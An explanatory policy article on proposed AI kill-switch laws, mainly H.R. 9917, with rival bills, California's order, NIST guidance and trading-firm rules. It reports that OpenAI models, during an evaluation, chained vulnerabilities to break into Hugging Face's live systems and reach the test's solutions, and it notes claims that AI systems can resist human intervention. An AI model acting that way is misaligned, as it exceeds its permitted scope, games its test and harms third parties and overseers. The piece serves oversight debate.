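Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a day, so defying an order could cost it less than obeying. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may be the stronger threat.

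By 5 October the bill had at least 11 cosponsors, including two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it, quite possibly Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in the new Congress.

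### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model did this during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They chained weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems, and reached the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database.

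Lieu's published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach may have sped up the bill's introduction, but it probably didn't shape the wording, which fits the breach badly. Nairametrics, however, calls the bill a direct response to incidents of this kind.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI could argue the breach wasn't a covered incident because it began in an evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment when they reached another company's servers. OpenAI could then argue that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

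OpenAI hadn't offered the unreleased model to customers or earned anything from selling it, so on a strict reading OpenAI would not have been a covered company with respect to that model. The government would have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol if that model met the revenue test. The government could also argue that the test applies to a company's technology as a whole rather than to each model separately.

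If the government won on both points, the breach would probably count as a loss-of-control scenario even without proof of $100 million in damage. The models went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, and entering another company's live systems was not OpenAI's goal.

Congress could fix the testing exemption by ending it as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. Extending the shutdown duty to models that a company uses only internally would be a bigger change, because many more experimental systems would need a shutdown switch. It may still be worthwhile, since developers test dangerous abilities before release and the systems that most need a switch may not have customers yet.

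### Arguments over the bill

Lieu argues that AI companies are not legally required to maintain a way to shut down their own systems. He considers this urgent because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions, and because powerful systems can resist human intervention. Moran presents the bill as stewardship and says AI should keep advancing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out his objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He said that, by most accounts, OpenAI's system did what it was directed to do and found vulnerabilities on the way. He accepts that the breach raised real security concerns but doesn't think this means the government should mandate a kill switch in advance. He also thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law quickly enough against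 a cyber intrusion.

He is probably right about speed. The Secretary would have to learn of an incident, establish that it met the definition and consult two other officials, while the company might have 15 days to report it. However, this objection applies only to the emergency order. The duty to maintain a switch would let the company's own staff stop the system in the meantime without asking anyone.

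Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. How serious this is depends on the department's rules. If the rules required only the four basic measures, a company could comply without building anything that stops the scripts an agent has already started or revokes its credentials. But companies can still do more than the law requires, and customers can ask for narrower controls.

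Finally, he expects that officials would misuse the power. The suspension of Fable 5 gives this some support, because Anthropic said the government's letter didn't explain its concern. But the government stopped that model with export controls, without a kill-switch law. H.R. 9917 would at least define the emergency, require a report to Congress and set a deadline for reconsideration. It would leave the export controls in place, though, so a future administration could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

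### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use the switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits.

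Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first and feared that an open-ended mandate would cover ordinary products. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

H.R. 9917 partly answers Paul, since very few medical products would meet its two thresholds. But a clinic's prescription checker may depend on a large model from another company. The clinic wouldn't have to build a kill switch, though its checker would stop working when the model's developer used one.

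The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike H.R. 9917, it would let the government act before an incident, but officials would have to predict the catastrophe. Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty to take reasonable care and a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so even a bill that passed Congress might not become law.

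### California's executive order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that could lead to a kill-switch requirement in California but doesn't impose one. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The legislature would normally have to pass any new requirement.

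In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a related bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. A kill switch is now one of several proposals under study. The state might also require independent inspectors inside AI companies and independent checks of the safety documents that companies already have to file. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

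Another proposal would widen California's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover. California would then require reports of the kind of incident that H.R. 9917 may not cover.

Federal law could still override the state's rules. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. By 26 November she had not published bill text matching the outline, according to Broadband Breakfast.

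### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. One of its recommendations, Manage 2.4, covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also recommends assigning responsibility for those mechanisms and making sure people understand their roles. Otherwise, staff on duty may not know who is allowed to shut the system down.

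The trigger in Manage 2.4 is much broader than the one in H.R. 9917. A chatbot that quotes wrong prices meets it by performing inconsistently with its intended use, even though it threatens nobody's life. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests setting thresholds for deactivation, working out which other systems will be affected and preserving material for investigators. It also suggests deciding in advance what a repaired system must achieve before it returns to service, which Article 26 does not specify.

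In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It warns against checking an agent's permissions only at startup, and also covers human approval, reversibility and recovery. Neither this guidance nor the UK agency's later advice on being able to halt agents immediately is law. However, a customer may require a supplier by contract to follow voluntary guidance, or a judge may treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

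### Older rules for trading firms

Financial regulators wrote kill-switch rules years before AI legislators did. These rules cover trading algorithms whether or not they use AI. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use.

A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. An operator with hundreds of AI agents needs the same kind of record, but none of the proposed kill-switch laws clearly requires one.

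EU law requires a kill function that cancels unfilled orders. It can't reverse completed trades, and cancelling orders wouldn't have stopped Knight Capital's old software from sending new ones.

The main US rule, the SEC's market access rule, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous. It is closer to a circuit breaker than a kill switch, because the software has to block the order before it reaches the market. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss.

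In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, proposed requiring algorithmic traders to have a kill switch. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

### Does anyone have to test the switch?

| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Testing of the stop function |
|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading rules | In effect | Required every year, under heavy load |
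| US market access rule | In effect | Annual review of the controls, but no specific test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required before sale, by implication |
| H.R. 9917 | Bill in committee | Not required |
| California's proposals | Under study | Ongoing independent verification |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No specific test |

The EU's trading rules are the most exact. As part of an annual self-assessment, a firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand stress. The tests must use at least twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months, so a firm that peaked at 40,000 messages a second must test at 80,000 or more. Testing at high volume makes sense because a malfunctioning algorithm can overload the same systems that have to carry the cancellations.

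Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale to ensure that they meet all the requirements in the same section. That section includes Article 14, which covers the stop control, so a provider should have to show that the control works, even though Article 14 itself doesn't mention testing. The Act doesn't require deployers to repeat the test after connecting the system to their own databases and tools, even though a stop is then more likely to break something.

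H.R. 9917 requires a company to "maintain" the ability to stop its system. A company whose switch fails has arguably not done so, but no clause requires it to test the switch. The department would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, so the first full test could take place during an emergency. The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch might discover the defect when the switch fails, fix it within 30 days and pay no penalty.

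The department could require tests in its rules or recommend them in the voluntary standards it must publish under the bill. California's proposal would go further by having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works.

A realistic shutdown test interrupts every customer of a popular model, even if it lasts only a minute. A company could instead stop the model on 1% of its servers each month and fully shut down a copy of the system once a year. The monthly test would show whether the shutdown command works on live machines. Neither test would show what happens to customers' own software when the whole model goes offline, so customers would have to rehearse that themselves.
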